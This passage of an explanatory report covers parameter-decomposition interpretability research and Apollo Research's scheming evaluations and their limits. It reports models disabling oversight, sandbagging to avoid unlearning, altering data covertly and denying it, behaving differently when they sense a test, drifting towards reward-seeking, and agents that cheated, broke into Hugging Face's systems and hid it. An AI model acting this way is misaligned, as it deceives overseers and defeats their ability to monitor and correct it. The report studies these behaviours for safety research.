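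If the pieces are real mechanisms, editing one should have a predictable effect. The team chose a piece that responds to the eyes of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and changed its output vector u to point towards the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. For comparison, the team trained small conventional adjustments, called LoRAs, to do the same thing. A LoRA trained on 947 examples beat the manual edit, with fewer side effects on both nearby and unrelated text. One trained on ten examples did better than the manual edit on nearby text but worse on unrelated text. The researchers admit that they picked an unusually easy case. Still, the manual edit needed no training examples, which could be an advantage for a behaviour such as deception, where reliably labelled examples are scarce.

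### Larger models

In the LessWrong post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers called their approach "more-or-less ready" for use on models people care about. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* was more cautious, saying the technique would likely need further iteration first.

The best evidence so far is a reason for caution about VPD. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tested it in September on one matrix from each of three larger models. They showed a language model four texts that activated the same piece and one that didn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. Random guessing scores 0.2. VPD scored 0.37 on GPT-2 small, 0.20 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.22 on Qwen-3-8B, so its pieces had almost no recognisable theme on Gemma and Qwen. Removing chosen VPD pieces from Qwen was also no more precise than removing random ones.

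Cao and colleagues were promoting a competing method, which scored 0.57 on Qwen, and they applied VPD to single matrices, whereas its inventors had decomposed a whole model at once. Better tuning might well improve VPD's results. But a plausible reason they give for its failure is that VPD evaluates a piece mainly by its effect on the final output, and in a deep model that signal has to travel back through many layers. Their own method evaluates pieces by whether they reproduce their matrix's output, and it ties each piece to a feature in the activations. Adding the matrix-output signal to VPD helped only slightly.

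The competing method drops the requirement that unimportant pieces be removable in any combination, because Cao and colleagues found that this requirement had mixed or harmful effects. The method can handle a model more than 100 times the size of the one VPD decomposed, partly because it omits the test meant to distinguish real mechanisms from invented ones. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) applies another method, which splits weights into units with few connections, to a still larger model, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-27B. Splitting the weights of a large model is clearly feasible, but nobody has yet shown that the parts would pass VPD's strictest tests.

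### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

By then, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely, after disappointing progress. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues wrote that they now wanted to start from problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, measure progress on concrete tasks, and try simple methods first.

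Sharkey had defended the ambitious programme six months earlier, in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (June 2025). He argued that mechanistic interpretability already had a paradigm, inherited largely from neuroscience and earlier work on neural networks, although people often describe the field as still looking for its basic assumptions. He saw the problems with single neurons, and later with sparse autoencoders, as anomalies of the kind that push a paradigm to develop, and he thought parameter decomposition could be the next stage.

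If he is right, the failures of sparse autoencoders are a reason to change the method and keep the aim. VPD supports him to some extent, because it went from toy networks to a language model in about 16 months and avoids feature splitting. But no one can say when a new paradigm will be ready, and Hobbhahn's objection to fundamental research was that it might arrive too late. VPD also hasn't yet met the pragmatists' standard, which is that a method should do a useful job better than simpler ones. In its most practical demonstration, it did worse than an ordinary LoRA given enough data.

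None of this work has found deception or a goal in a model. The VPD researchers studied pronouns, closing brackets, emoticons and how the model attends to earlier words. Cao and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small predicts which name comes next in a sentence, and how it gets from particular news organisations to news in general. A 67-million-parameter model that struggles with much of ordinary English is also poorly suited to studying scheming.

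The researchers have proposed uses that are closer to Apollo's original purpose. Braun and colleagues suggested monitoring a model for unusual mechanisms, which might raise an alarm without anyone having to define deception first. Bushnaq and colleagues suggested decomposing only the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's parameters. This method would suit the models the AI Security Institute trained to conceal their beliefs, because researchers already know what those models are hiding and could check whether the pieces reveal it.

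## The scheming evaluations and the limits they met

While Sharkey's team was decomposing toy networks, Apollo's evaluations team tested some of the most capable models available. The tests produced clear examples of deceptive behaviour, but inferring a model's goals from them was much harder.

### How a scheming evaluation works

In a scheming evaluation, researchers set up a situation where deceiving people would help a model achieve its goal. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from a Washington think tank, describes the usual method. Researchers give the model a goal and access to tools or sensitive information, then add competing instructions, a threat of shutdown or a chance to evade oversight. They record the model's actions and, where the developer allows it, its chain of thought.

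In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, a talk on a study he led at Apollo, Alexander Meinke explains why researchers build so much of the scenario themselves. To scheme, a model needs a goal that it can pursue coherently. It also has to know that its developers don't want it to have that goal and would stop it from pursuing it openly, and then conclude that it should work against them in secret. A model that got this far by itself would try to hide it, and researchers might never notice. Apollo therefore writes the goal and the facts about the developers into the test and checks whether the model draws the conclusion. Apollo calls scheming under these conditions "in-context" scheming.

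In one scenario, the model helps plan a city's traffic and is told to put public transport first. While reading the files it needs, it finds a message in which its developers say they care more about general traffic and will shut the model off if their monitoring shows it doing something else. Apollo records whether the model interferes with the monitoring before it makes its planning decision.

Apollo also varies how hard it pushes the model. In *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025), it compares three versions:

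| Version | What Apollo gives the model | What scheming would show |
|---|---|---|
| Strong nudge | A goal, and the instruction that nothing else matters | The model is able to scheme |
| No nudge | A goal only | A mixture of ability and tendency |
| No goal | Neither | A tendency the model learned in training |

A model that schemes even once after a strong nudge is capable of scheming, but the rate is hard to interpret. If one model schemes in 70% of runs and another in 30%, the first may be better at spotting the opportunity or just more willing to take it. A rate of zero can mean that the model lacks the ability, lacks the inclination or has recognised that it is being tested. Apollo considers the no-goal version its only clean measurement of a tendency, and could use it in only one test, the one for sandbagging.

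### Six models in December 2024

In the study Meinke led, Apollo tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. It reported that all except GPT-4o were capable of in-context scheming. *Models Can Use Tools in Deceptive Ways* reports that o1 was generally the most prone to it.

Some scenarios tested covert subversion, in which a model does something its developers don't want while trying to avoid detection. Others tested deferred subversion, in which it behaves as they expect for the wrong reasons, or deliberately underperforms ("sandbags"). Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Opus sometimes disabled their oversight. o1 altered data so subtly that a person checking it might see nothing wrong or mistake the change for an accident. Even when Apollo gave them no goal, several models sandbagged to avoid a procedure that would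 have removed some of what they had learned. In other cases, Apollo could detect the behavior only by comparing many runs.

Apollo asked models that had misbehaved whether they had done so. Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Opus usually admitted it, but Meinke says o1 kept lying in more than 85% of cases. These denials are some of the study's best evidence of deception, because a model that acts and then denies the action is unlikely to have made an innocent mistake. However, o1 could still have been playing a role.

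Critics objected that Apollo's prompts had produced the behaviour. If a model is told that nothing matters except its goal, it is arguably following instructions when it resists being shut off. Harry Mayne, a doctoral researcher at Oxford, told Transformer for its article *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that scheming requires intent, so the model has to act of its own volition. Another researcher complained in the same article that trying a prompt and announcing a discovery isn't enough. He wanted to know how likely the behaviour is, what makes it more likely and what mechanism causes it.

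Apollo answers that it meant the strongly nudged tests as an existence proof. Before these tests, a developer could argue that its model was safe because it could not reason its way to scheming. Apollo Research (2024) concluded that this general argument no longer worked and recommended that developers monitor the chain of thought of their most capable models. The answer is convincing about models' ability to scheme, and the runs without a nudge give it some further support. It is a weaker defence of the paper's abstract, which says that models "readily engage in such behaviours". *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical paper about research on scheming, quotes that line.

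When Apollo repeated the tests on newer models in 2025, more capable ones schemed more often on average, though the results varied widely between tasks. An early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even inside the company. The version Anthropic released schemed about half as often without a nudge, but showed no significant change with a strong one. Apollo later said it was unsure whether its advice had been right or too cautious. It had not known how Anthropic trained the model or which safeguards would surround it, and found it hard to infer from such artificial scenarios what would happen in real use.

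### Tests meant as an early warning

Apollo had also tried to anticipate when models would become able to scheme. In May 2024 it built "precursor" tests of two skills it thought a scheming model would need: reasoning about itself and keeping track of what other people know. In one test, the model orders supplies for a party to reveal a baby's sex and has to keep the parent from finding out early. Apollo relied on these tests when it assessed GPT-4o for OpenAI.

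A year later, Apollo checked whether its precursor tests would have warned of scheming. It ran 22 models 100 times on each precursor test and each scheming test, at three levels of difficulty, and published the results in *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025). Precursor scores correlated strongly with a model's general ability (0.816). Scheming scores had a weaker correlation with general ability (0.412) that was not statistically significant, perhaps because the scheming tests also measure a model's willingness to scheme.

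The easy precursor tests, which contained many hints, were somewhat useful for predicting scheming. The hard ones were useless or misleading. They often depended on one unusual insight, and even very capable models missed it and scored zero. Apollo also looked for a safe threshold, a precursor score below which no model schemed much. The thresholds it found often held only because the cutoff for what counted as scheming was very high, at 0.85 in one example.

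AI companies' safety policies often rely on early-warning tests of this kind, but Apollo Research judged the ones it studied clearly too unreliable for that purpose. It recommended testing directly for the dangerous ability wherever possible. The analysis covers only two small sets of tests, both with known flaws, so other precursors might be more reliable.

### Training models not to scheme

In 2025 Apollo and OpenAI tried to train models not to scheme. They counted covert actions, a broader category than scheming. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines these as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task.

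The researchers wrote a short set of principles that forbids covert actions and strategic deception and requires the model to share its reasoning and refer conflicts to people. They then trained versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read the principles and reason about them before acting. To test whether the training carried over to new situations, they used 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, which other researchers had built separately from the training material. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. In a separate test on conversations that resembled ordinary ChatGPT use, deception fell much less, from 31.4% to 14.2%.

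OpenAI pointed out that a large fall could mean the models had stopped scheming or had learned to hide it better, two possibilities that would look the same from the outside. The training had also made the models more likely to recognise a test, as had ordinary training meant only to improve their abilities.

The researchers therefore edited o3's reasoning to see whether thoughts about being tested affected its behaviour. When they removed such thoughts, covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%, according to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). Inserting such thoughts lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. The starting rates differ, presumably because researchers can remove these thoughts only from runs that contain them. Believing it was in a test made o3 take fewer covert actions, so it may well take them more often in real use than in evaluations. However, the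 experiment changed only o3's written reasoning, and a model might recognise a test without writing that down.

Some researchers have not found this effect. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* reports that models acted about the same whether they believed they were in a test or in real use, and that researchers from Google DeepMind and LASR found the same thing. But it also reports that the automated tools for detecting such beliefs were unreliable in ways that became clear only when a person read the records, so it is hard to be confident that the models held the beliefs attributed to them. The o3 experiment avoids some of this uncertainty because the researchers themselves added or removed the thoughts.

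### Evaluation awareness in 2026

At first, Apollo could address evaluation awareness partly by repairing its scenarios. In its 2025 retests, Apollo corrected implausible dates and file sizes that models had noticed. Models mentioned being in a test, and acted on it, in fewer than 1% of the runs Apollo checked, though it described the check as superficial. In a talk that November, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) put the rate at 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning, in which a grader rewards a model's successful attempts.

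In February 2026 Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its preliminary tests had found no egregious misalignment, but the model very often said that it was being evaluated. Apollo therefore didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment "without substantial further experiments", according to an explanation quoted in *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* by gentic.news. Apollo's founders had predicted that capable models would eventually fool such tests, but nobody has shown that Opus 4.6 did so.

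In May, Apollo reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had yet observed, according to Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming*. The rate seemed to fall in July, when mentions of possibly being in an alignment test appeared in 16% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to the trade site Forkast. Apollo warned that the new model might be less aware of the tests, or might only be showing its awareness less.

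Counting what a model writes can't settle that, so researchers have begun to look for awareness in the activations. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic built probes from contrasting sets of prompts and also used a tool that puts activations into words. Apollo Research reports that these methods found unspoken awareness 6.5% of the time, while the model expressed awareness in its reasoning 0.8% of the time. Anthropic later used natural language autoencoders, which also explain activations in words, and found signs of awareness 16% of the time although the model never mentioned it.

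These percentages depend on the tools being right, and probes for awareness could have the same labelling problems as probes for deception. Anthropic has somewhat better evidence from another experiment, in which it suppressed the internal representations linked to evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Some forms of misaligned behaviour became more common, which suggests that the representations affected what the models did, as thoughts about testing had affected what o3 did.

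### A science of scheming

In May 2026 Apollo Research announced that evaluations were now its "second priority". Its main research would be a "Science of Scheming", which studies whether and how future training will produce models that scheme. Apollo reasoned that evaluations describe existing models and can't be used to predict what the next generation will do.

Apollo wants to know whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default, and whether training against those preferences will fail. It is particularly worried about reinforcement learning on long tasks, which may reward subtle deception, breaking rules or acquiring resources. Models might also learn to behave well only where they expect oversight. Apollo still uses evaluations to find out which behaviours recur across models and which are specific to one. Two months later, it assessed GPT-5.6 Sol and found no evidence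 that its risk of catastrophic scheming was substantially higher than that of the comparison models.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, which Apollo and OpenAI published in July, is an example of the new approach. The researchers took versions of o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it chose. Later versions sided with the grader more often. Apollo concluded that the reinforcement learning used for real products increases reward-seeking.

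The experiment gives better evidence of motives than a count of covert actions does, because the model must choose between pleasing the grader and doing what people want. It also suggests that the recent fall in visible misbehaviour may only reflect models getting better at doing what they think a grader rewards. But the researchers had to implant the beliefs, and they studied a single training run. A model that seeks reward also isn't necessarily scheming, since it may have no plan beyond its current task.

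### Calls for access

Apollo can't do much of this research from outside a company. It has argued for more access since at least April 2024, when it contributed to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). By May 2026 its case was more urgent, and it wanted evaluators to assume that evaluation awareness is always present and distorts every test they run without inside access.

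Apollo asked for unedited chains of thought, permission to fine-tune models, versions with fewer safeguards, and access to activations. If a company can suppress a model's awareness of being tested, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same. It suggested protected, isolated environments to keep the companies' secrets safe.

In July, Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) extended the argument to models still in training. A finished model could escape detection if it chose carefully when to scheme and nobody could follow its reasoning, but an earlier version might be less careful. Outside assessors could therefore test intermediate versions, inspect the training data and the tasks the model practised on, and review how the developer responded to warning signs. The developer's response matters because repeatedly correcting suspicious-looking reasoning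 may train the model to write reasoning that looks innocent.

Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training. It also says that nobody has yet seen a coherent schemer emerge outside an experiment, so researchers wouldn't know how to test for one correctly even with perfect access. Apollo intends to carry out such assessments itself, which gives it an interest in their becoming standard. But companies use models internally before releasing them, which is a reason to start earlier regardless of Apollo's interest. Hobbhahn told Axios, in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), that external deployment was "just no longer the important barrier for harm".

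An incident that same month supported him. Of the roughly 10,000 agents OpenAI had started in a cybersecurity evaluation, about 700 helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organisation METR, told a Senate subcommittee that the agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and then spent days trying to hide it (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the final model could not have caught the incident, because it happened much earlier in development.

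Hobbhahn testified at the same hearing on 30 September. He called the recent incidents "warning shots" and said that models were improving faster than the tools to monitor or control them. He recommended independent evaluations throughout development, stronger monitoring, and preserving people's ability to inspect models' reasoning. When Senator Ruben Gallego asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form people could no longer clearly interpret, Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months." Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason in language that was not entirely English and that they could not fully understand. Hobbhahn said researchers could train other models to translate it, but that this seemed "a very brittle solution".

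Also in September, leading AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo welcomed this but warned that it might achieve little if the evaluators lacked resources or their findings had little influence on the companies' decisions. In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), Apollo also narrowed its focus to whether models try to subvert the means of aligning and controlling them or their successors. A developer should be able to show that training didn't reward such subversion, that strong tests found no tendency towards it, that no model attempted it inside the company, and that people would notice a model reasoning about it.

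In November Apollo announced a first attempt to check claims like these from inside OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how six of its staff will work there for four months, examining training, evaluations, internal use and the readability of models' reasoning. OpenAI will restrict what they can see but has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of the work.
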